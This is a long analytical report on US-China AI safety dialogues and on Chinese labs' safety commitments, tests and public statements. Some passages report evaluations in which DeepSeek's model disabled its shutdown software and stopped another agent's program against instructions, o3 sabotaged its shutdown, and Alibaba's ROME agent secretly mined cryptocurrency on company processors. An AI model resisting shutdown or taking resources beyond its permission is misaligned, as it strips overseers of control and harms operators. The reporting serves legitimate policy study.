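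Its AI recommendations are surprisingly ambitious. The delegations wanted official talks on AI safety and security, focused on testing methods that would work in both countries, and an agreement between the governments not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. They also called for a high-level dialogue on loss of control between "leading labs and AI safety experts", protected from changes in the wider relationship.

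The last proposal is important because it calls for contact between labs and a Chinese delegation endorsed it. But neither delegation included anyone from a company that trains frontier models. The Chinese side consisted largely of academics and people from industry bodies, and the eight Americans included consultants, investors and an insurance executive. The delegations could recommend that DeepSeek and OpenAI talk about loss of control, but they had no way of knowing whether either company would want to.

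The delegations seem to have recognized the problem themselves. They asked for future dialogues to include AI companies and for official delegations to include more technical experts. They also recommended that Washington make it easier for Chinese AI scholars to get visas for conferences.

### Concordia AI's count and its visit to OpenAI

These are only some of the meetings. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. That count could include series with British or European experts in which no American took part. A 2024 count found eight unofficial dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of which focused on the safety and governance of frontier models.

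Concordia AI is an intermediary, not a developer. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that in July 2026 the organization launched a new version of a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. But Concordia can't accept an invitation on behalf of Alibaba or make a promise for the Cyberspace Administration.

In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed staff on China's approach to AI safety. According to Maxwell's summary of a Politico report of 18 November, Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work on safety and governance, said they had discussed Chinese AI research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference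 in Berkeley and at events around the UN General Assembly.

According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Maxwell does not report what Concordia answered.

Any answer would have been an informed guess, since only Chinese leaders could agree to a slowdown on China's behalf. But the questions, which came about a month after Amodei published his essay on pacing, suggest that some American researchers did not simply assume that "the Chinese won't pause". They asked an intermediary, but if they had been in regular contact with engineers at DeepSeek or Zhipu, they could have asked those engineers directly, at least about their own views.

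Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Maxwell doesn't say when these took place, who attended or what they covered, so it is hard to tell whether this was a serious technical exchange or a single appearance on a panel.

The visit is better evidence that Americans are willing to talk than that Chinese developers are. OpenAI hosted Concordia, a Chinese organisation, and sent technical staff to listen, but nobody has reported that anyone from a Chinese lab took part. Concordia also has a reason to describe both sides as curious about each other, because its work depends on their wanting to talk.

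### What Chinese policy experts proposed

Several Chinese policy experts set out in 2026 what they would want from talks with the United States. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the newsletter AI Safety China summarised the views of four of them, Fu Ying, Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Cai Cuihong, who all favoured some form of cooperation. Concordia, which publishes the newsletter, may have been more likely to notice experts who support dialogue, so their agreement is weaker evidence of willingness to talk than it appears.

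Fu, the former vice foreign minister who called in Munich for cooperation on catastrophic risks, also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The other three have been more detailed.

Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the Brookings dialogue, published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* in September, shortly before the official talks in New York. The article recommends starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals (Xiao, 2026). The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, and draw up voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. A technical group could meet regularly to compare ways of testing models before release. Agencies on each side could name people to contact in an AI emergency.

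To show why this is worthwhile, she cites the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly helped to contain, although the American and Chinese governments had no arrangement for helping each other.

Xiao thinks official talks will go better if Washington does not announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them, and if people stop treating every AI development as part of a rivalry. She presents these steps as helpful, not as conditions. She also criticises her own government, which makes it harder to dismiss her as its mouthpiece. She writes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks and was leaving much of that to the Americans.

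Sun, a colleague of Xiao's, proposes extending the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and bringing it into the UN. He also wants the two countries to assess risks that cross borders, such as losing control of AI agents.

Cai, the Fudan scholar who opposes rules defined by the United States alone, wants the two sides to exchange reports of safety incidents, methods of evaluating models and experience with red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). She does not want AI governance to become a closed club for a few technological powers, and she warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats.

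Her warning about open-source models points to a likely dispute. The London signatories, who included Chinese scientists, accepted that developers might have to delay releasing an open-weight model with dangerous hacking abilities. Cai might accept such a rule too if it were narrow and both countries wrote it. But an American official who proposed it while Washington was restricting Chinese firms would probably hear that safety was an excuse to hurt China's most successful AI exports.

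In one of the more surprising Chinese proposals, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust is rebuilt. Like others who cite Cold War arms control, Dong would start with checks, by rigorously testing a model's most worrying abilities before release. Many American sceptics could agree with most of that, but the proposal leaves open who would do the testing, and Chinese and American experts would probably start to disagree there.

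### Who was in the room

The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS) website lists 47 people who signed a statement at one or more of the first three meetings. Only four worked for companies that train frontier models. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice. Concordia AI adds two names from Shanghai: Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American developer xAI.

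In total, four people from Chinese developers signed statements at the first four meetings, compared with one employee and one adviser from American developers. These numbers are small, and they exclude anyone who attended without signing. Two of the four meetings were also in China, which made it easier for Chinese executives to come. Still, if Chinese developers were the ones avoiding such meetings, one would expect fewer signatories from Chinese developers than from American ones. Zhang Peng in particular runs a major Chinese lab, so he could decide whether its staff should talk to foreigners about safety, as far as the government allowed.

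DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among these names, and neither are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers have not published their invitations, so outsiders cannot tell whether these companies declined or were never invited.

American lab staff may find it easier to meet Chinese experts in a third country. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body affiliated with the Chinese state. Xiao recommends meeting in third countries or online because she worries that taking part could make later travel or academic exchange harder for researchers.

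The people who attend unofficial dialogues are not typical of their countries' experts. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises organisers to choose people who will engage constructively, for example because they are keen to work with others on safety. This is sensible advice for running a good meeting, but it means that a friendly meeting reveals little about the people the organisers left out.

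Participants in unofficial dialogues may be more optimistic about official talks than people who have negotiated for the government. In a small poll, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave better than even odds of productive talks to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

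A sample of thirteen people, mostly one diplomat's contacts, is weak evidence. Years of frustrating negotiations may have made the former officials too pessimistic, and the dialogue participants may have known more about what Chinese experts currently think. But people who enjoy meeting their Chinese counterparts quite likely overestimate what governments will agree to.

The Chinese government can also influence who attends from its side. Officials may be happy to let Fu Ying discuss loss of control with foreigners because they know her well and trust her to stay within limits, but they might not trust a 28-year-old engineer at Moonshot in the same way. Her attendance is therefore weak evidence about whether such an engineer would take part. It is better evidence about what the government will allow. The government has let prominent people sign statements calling for red lines and has sent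 officials to listen to them.

The same people also appear repeatedly. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Xiao took part in both the National Committee's dialogue and the Brookings one. A dozen dialogues that draw on the same circle of willing experts are not a dozen separate signs of Chinese willingness, just as three refusals caused by one travel ban count as one.

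More people may join unofficial dialogues now that the governments have started talking. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China" (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026). Chinese engineers who wanted to attend a workshop in 2025 had to guess whether it was acceptable, but since September 2026 they have been able to point to an official dialogue with the same purpose.

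### Whether governments took up the ideas

It is hard to prove that any unofficial dialogue changed official policy, partly because an official who adopts an idea from a private meeting doesn't need to say where it came from, and often has a reason not to. Edelman says that governments have "total deniability" over the results of such dialogues.

Carnegie Endowment (2025), which traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, makes the clearest claim of influence. It concludes that Chinese scientists who took part in international forums and statements helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. But one of its main examples is the Bletchley summit, which governments organised, so it is hard to tell how much private meetings contributed.

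Some of the Beijing red lines also appear in the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025. The framework, which is guidance for developers and not law, sets red lines for hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. Two scientists from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai one. They could easily have brought the ideas into the framework, but safety researchers elsewhere were already writing about the same dangers.

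The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is a better candidate. In July 2025 Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and others held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. In May 2026 Xiao and Cai both proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, and on 3 September Xiao called for emergency contact points. The Americans made their proposal less than three weeks later.

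The timing proves little, because hotlines between rivals are an old idea and Bessent's staff could easily have thought of one themselves. But the earlier discussions may help explain why China agreed so quickly. By the time Chinese officials received the proposal in September, well-known Chinese scholars had already argued for something similar, which made it easier to accept without seeming to give in to Washington.

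The National Committee's recommendations have had mixed results. The two governments started official talks within a year, although alarm over Mythos would probably have led to them anyway. Neither government has announced anything like the dialogue between leading labs on loss of control that the committee recommended. Government approval would help, but the labs would also have to agree to send people.

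## What Chinese labs have said, signed and published on safety

Most of the Chinese experts who signed the scientists' statements were academics, so their signatures are weak evidence about the companies. Chinese developers have themselves signed commitments, published test results and talked about risk, though most have done less of this than the leading American labs.

No Chinese or American AI developer seems to have announced a safety meeting held just between companies from the two countries, though such meetings may have taken place privately. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had attended two unpublicised meetings on AI safety with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. But the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, not from companies that build frontier models.

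### Promises in Seoul and in China

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point.

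When the Paris summit opened, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, but Zhipu and Mistral, the leading French developer, had not. American signatories have also fallen short. Google published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises.

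Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, which the AI Industry Alliance of China published in December 2024. Its 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release by attacking them, protect data, and disclose their models' abilities and limits. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledge did not require companies to define a level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model. A revised version in July 2025 added commitments to cooperate internationally on AI safety and guard against frontier risks. An engineer at a signatory who wanted to meet Americans could therefore cite a pledge the industry had already endorsed.

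### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. His fullest statement of 2026, if it is genuine, comes from a meeting with investors on 20 May. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a transcript in July under the title *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* ("Liang Wenfeng's remarks, from a WeChat group"). Huxiu warned that software had produced the text from a recording Huxiu had not heard, that the text didn't distinguish between speakers, and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that a Chinese newspaper obtained a record of the meeting and consulted an institution involved in the investment, but DeepSeek had still not officially confirmed the remarks by October.

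In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He expects to get there in steps. DeepSeek has already taught its models to reason in writing and is now working on agents. The next steps are models that keep learning after training, then a "singularity" at which models improve themselves, and finally robots. Huxiu's summary of the talk covers the company's vision, research plan, prices, chips and management, but not safety. Investors may not have asked about it. Still, many American researchers consider self-improving AI the most dangerous of these steps, while the summary presents it as a milestone.

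Liang also wants to keep giving the technology away, and Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is likely to keep its top models open-source. A self-improving model that anyone could download would alarm many of the scientists who met in London in April. Liang seems to regard openness as part of doing good, and in the transcript he says the company began with "very great goodwill" towards the world.

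Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was gloomier at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He said that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should help protect society from the effects. He was worried about jobs, not loss of control, but he was willing to say publicly that his company's product might do great harm.

DeepSeek published safety tests with its paper on the R1 reasoning model, which appeared in Nature in September 2025. The company acknowledged that people could fairly easily trick the model into giving harmful answers if they ran it without extra protections. DeepSeek reportedly also tests its models for frontier risks, but SCSP notes that the company doesn't publish those results.

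Outsiders have filled part of the gap. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations on a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In one evaluation, the model was warned that it was about to be shut down. It disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when explicitly told to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

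OpenAI's models have had the same problem. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown, and did so much less often when told to allow the shutdown. Engineers at the two companies would have much to compare, but nothing in the record shows whether DeepSeek's engineers would want to. Fangcun had no help from DeepSeek and used the same access as any paying customer. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when journalists asked about the results.

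### Zhipu

Zhipu has the strongest record of the Chinese companies. It signed the Seoul commitments and has answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaires, and its chief executive and chief scientist have both signed scientists' statements. The institute's graders found it "more transparent than its Chinese peers" and credited it with some useful incident-response arrangements (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026).

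Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a co-founder, wrote a letter to staff in July 2026 about the company's plans for the next two years. According to *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, the letter's four priorities are long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "complete self-training", and safety governance. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had raised about HK$31 billion by selling new shares, money it said it would spend by the end of 2027. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that will go to safety. But Zhipu named safety as a priority to its own employees, which is harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

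In an internal memo that month, Tang also argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). This argument suits a company that gives its models away and cannot freely buy American chips. But Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so Tang was not just repeating the government's position. Someone who believes that sharing makes AI safer has little reason in principle to refuse to compare safety tests with Americans.

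By November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, a critical path to AGI. He also thought it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Tang is warning about something he is trying to build, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have done for years.

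### Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. He spent far more time on the opportunity than on the danger. Alibaba's engineers have been more forthcoming about safety. That month the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that developers can use to screen out harmful requests and answers.

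Alibaba researchers also published one of the most useful accounts of a safety failure from any company. At the end of 2025 they described ROME, an agent they had been training to write software and use a computer. After the company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, the researchers found that the agent had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. An American lab would learn something from the account, and Alibaba published it even though it is slightly embarrassing to the company. It is therefore hard to believe that its engineers would be unable to discuss a similar incident in a private meeting.

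The record on Moonshot is much thinner. In January 2026 its founder, Yang Zhilin, told a conference in Beijing that he had asked the company's Kimi model whether people should keep developing AGI even though it might threaten humanity. The model answered that giving up would mean accepting a limit on human civilisation. Yang seemed to agree, though he had at least thought about the danger.

Moonshot's conduct changed in October 2026, when it limited the hacking abilities of its newest model, and in November Tencent did something similar with Hy4, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent removed training data on writing exploits, reverse engineering and breaking into systems, and kept only "defensive" content.

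The method matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can fairly cheaply undo the training most developers use to make a finished model refuse dangerous requests. A model that has never seen the dangerous material is harder to misuse, because someone has to teach it the skill from scratch. The filtering also makes Tencent's model less useful to security companies, which use the same knowledge to test their clients' defences. Tencent may have had motives besides safety, such as pleasing regulators or reassuring foreign customers after a series of AI-driven cyberattacks. It also promised to publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, along with Hy4's weights, so anyone can check whether it kept that promise.

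### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published far more on severe risk than any of the companies. Its framework with Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. The framework is based on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that development should follow the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, so that neither gets far ahead.

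In a roughly 100-page report in July 2025, the laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models against these lines. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, but none crossed the one for hacking. The researchers could not rule out that most had reached the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. The newsletter Import AI described the findings as very similar to those of Western labs, despite the two countries' different politics.

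The laboratory is therefore a natural partner for Americans who want to compare test results. But it is a research institute and has less commercial reason than Moonshot or DeepSeek to keep quiet about the weaknesses of popular models, so its openness is not good evidence of how open those companies would be.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Americans who want to meet the Chinese counterpart of the U.S. government's AI testers usually end up meeting the China AI Safety and Development Association, which can be confusing because of the association's history.

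Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes what followed. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference were enthusiastic about the idea. In July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups then competed to become China's institute. They set up organizations in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute, but months went by without an official announcement.

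The association finally appeared at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. China combined many of the competing institutions rather than choosing one. The association includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations. The association's Chinese name translates as "research network", which describes it better than "association".

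Singer and colleagues give several reasons for this design: it let the government avoid picking a winner, required no new agency, and gave China a single voice abroad without placing new safety requirements on Chinese developers. The association's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, but it can also advise the government. It has no power over companies. Its exact relationship with the state is unclear, although its leaders have credibly claimed official support. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

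The association is a good first contact for an American hoping to talk to Chinese developers, but not the only one they would need. Its core members are universities and research institutes, so it cannot accept an invitation for DeepSeek or explain what Alibaba found in its latest tests. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety and provides testing services to the military industry, which might worry American lawyers. An American lab might want to meet Tsinghua's researchers but hesitate to meet the whole network.

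The association's existence is decent evidence that Beijing wants to take part in international discussions of frontier risk, including outside the United Nations, but weaker evidence that Beijing is worried about that risk. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported the association mostly to have a place in those discussions.

### How much testing comes with a release

Chinese developers have promised to test their models and be open about them, but they seldom publish the results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises what it found:

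| | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures are poor, especially for companies that release open weights, because a test result that arrives after launch is too late to stop people from downloading the model. But the count probably makes Chinese developers look worse than they are. It goes back to 2021, when hardly anyone tested for dangerous abilities, and a tiny translation model presumably counts as much as a flagship. It's also hard to know how much Chinese and American companies differ without a matching count for the American ones.

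Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, and the results of China's mandatory security assessments go to the regulator. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted in December 2025 that Chinese rules on incident reporting and content labels gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies had in some respects. But the mandatory assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content, so a company can pass them without checking whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

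The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated member of the association, has run regular safety tests since April 2024 and works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

The companies' secrecy about their tests is a reason to hold talks as well as a reason to doubt them. Americans can download DeepSeek's models, but they can't see what the company found in its private tests or how it decided to respond.

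### The companies' silence on pacing

When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, other American lab leaders responded at once. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps (Global Times, *GT Economic Investigates*, 2026). The best-known Chinese responses came from the government and state media. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do not appear to have responded as companies.

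The Chinese labs' silence is very weak evidence of refusal. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democracies would coordinate with each other and governments would deal with China, so there was nothing for the Chinese labs to accept. China's foreign ministry also commented within two days. After that, a Chinese company that welcomed the idea would have been publicly contradicting its government, and one that attacked it would have gained little.

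The closest thing to a reply from inside a Chinese lab is a personal blog post published on 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Liu described watching AI catch up with his skills. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates the most heated passages. Liu said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and he compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

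Liu expects the technology he works on to end his career, but he said that if he stopped, other companies would build it anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Bessent gives much the same reason for not pausing. Coordination is meant to solve this problem, so it would be premature to assume that Liu would never talk to Americans, and he might well be more interesting to meet than a polite executive.

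The reaction to the post is more worrying. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang argues that the Chinese people closest to American AI researchers are starting to believe that hostility to China is the Americans' only motive. People who comment on viral posts are not a representative sample of engineers. But if Zhang is right, some engineers who would have accepted an invitation in 2024 might now decline one from Anthropic.

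Chinese experts outside the companies have been clearer in opposing a slowdown. Gao Wen, who runs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. But Gao was not rejecting dialogue. He was speaking at a forum on international AI cooperation, and making systems trustworthy is one of the main things a safety dialogue would cover.

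### Talking about catastrophe

Chinese company leaders have generally said less than American ones about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known Chinese signatories were academics. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua was similarly blunt at a Shanghai conference in 2024, where he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

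The difference had narrowed by 2026 but remained. Roytburg reports that in September Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security, and that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. No head of a Chinese lab seems to have said anything comparable. Tang's remarks about human oversight come closest, but they are much milder.

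jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, suggests that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That would explain why Tencent's chief AI scientist could call recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If people expect AI to become about as capable as a good engineer and then level off, they have less reason to fear losing control of it. But this is one observer's impression, and it doesn't fit Alibaba, whose chief executive has named superintelligence as the goal.

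Business pressures probably explain more of the difference. SCSP observes that a Chinese developer's most pressing worry is usually breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could threaten its business this year. A founder in that position gains little by announcing that the product might end civilisation, while American founders can say so and still raise billions of dollars.

Chinese lab founders may soon find it easier to talk about the dangers of AI, because they can now cite the Communist Party's main theory journal, Qiushi. In mid-November 2026 it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

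### Reputation and instruction

Seventeen companies signed the Chinese industry safety pledge, but their signatures reveal little about their motives. A company may have signed because it cares about safety, because it wants to look responsible, or because an official suggested it. Signing required almost nothing of a company and refusing might have annoyed a ministry, so an unwilling company had nearly as much reason to sign as a willing one. DeepSeek's signature should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it would meet OpenAI. If the government did encourage companies to sign, though, it presumably doesn't object to their working on frontier risk.

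Zhipu's signature in Seoul is better evidence because Beijing probably did not order it, given that Beijing did not sign the ministers' statement there. Zhipu more likely signed for its reputation, since being listed with OpenAI and Google is good publicity for a young company. The missing framework supports that reading. But Zhipu's leaders continued to appear afterwards, in Venice and in the institute's surveys, when there was much less publicity to gain.

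Acts that go against a company's own interests are harder to dismiss. Alibaba's researchers admitted that their agent had misused the company's own computers, DeepSeek acknowledged in a leading journal that people could trick its model, and Tencent gave up some of Hy4's usefulness. But none of this involved meeting a foreigner. An engineer doesn't need permission to travel to publish a paper, and nobody can accuse her of passing secrets to Anthropic by doing so. A company might therefore publish openly and still be too nervous to send anyone to meet foreigners in Singapore.

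An American lab that wanted to find out whether Chinese developers would talk about safety could reasonably start by asking Zhipu to discuss the safety framework it promised in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written one and could explain what they found difficult.

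## Studies of documents and co-authorship: which topics the two sides could discuss

Zhipu's missing safety framework is one possible subject for a first meeting. Researchers have looked for others by comparing what institutions in the two countries write and counting how often their researchers write papers together. Unlike the record of meetings, this evidence doesn't depend on which experts the organisers invited. It can help someone write a better invitation, though it can't show whether a lab would accept.

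### What 44 documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones, collected in April 2024. They included regulations, draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what institutions tell people at home. That was sensible, since a Chinese committee has less reason to please Americans in a technical standard than in an international declaration.

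The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and tagged 430 quotations by the risk they described or the way of governing AI they proposed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject and resolved their differences through discussion. They did not measure how often independent readers would agree, so another team might have judged some subjects differently.

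| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
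| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most about fairly ordinary risks. Both want AI products to work properly and users to know what they are dealing with. They agree only moderately about dangerous capabilities, which matter most for a safety dialogue.

Chemical weapons are an example of "moderate" overlap between the American and Chinese documents. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would help someone build such a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft, then removed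 the mention from a later one. The Chinese documents also expressed some concern about models that copy themselves or escape human control, but much less than the American ones did.

Both countries have also introduced registration rules, but for different kinds of AI. Biden's order required developers to report powerful models, meaning any whose training used more than 10^26 calculations. China makes companies file their algorithms with the internet regulator if the service could sway or mobilise the public.

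The sample was unbalanced, so the study largely compares American officials with Chinese companies. About 85 percent of the American quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, while nearly half of the Chinese ones came from companies. President Trump has revoked that order, although the testing of frontier models returned to the American agenda in 2026.

Chinese documents have also changed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a safety framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. The framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Repeating the study of the 2024 documents with current ones might well show more Chinese agreement on loss of control.

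Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different subjects for different people:

- Governments should discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals.
- Standards bodies should discuss reliability and other matters of ordinary product safety.
- An industry coalition that labels the origin of images and videos should bring in Chinese companies, or hold separate talks with them.
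- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as thresholds based on computing power and the use of AI to test other AI.

The recommendation for governments matches how Bessent described the coming talks in May 2026, when he spoke of best practices and of keeping models from "non-state actors". Mythos probably influenced that description far more than an academic paper did.

Protecting model weights from theft, which the paper also covers, is a less promising topic now than when the paper was written. Theft was a concern in both countries' documents, but DeepSeek and Moonshot give their weights away, so they would have little to gain from a workshop on securing them.

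Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that the topics the two sides agree on aren't necessarily the most useful to discuss. If they already agree about reliability, they may have little to tell each other, while an American and a Chinese tester who treat chemical weapons differently could quickly learn something.

### One word for safety and security

A sceptic can object that the documents agree only in translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security and translators have to choose. One Chinese standard for generative AI has the official English title "Basic security requirements", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the same word as "safety" in most of the text. An American might take the standard for a cybersecurity manual after reading only the official title, or expect a document about accidents after reading only the translation.

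According to CSET, one Chinese AI standard names more than 30 safety risks. Some are familiar outside China too, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data. Others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western observers have been too quick to see agreement, and warns of an "imagined convergence". It cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Its main example is the Chinese industry's safety pledge of December 2024.

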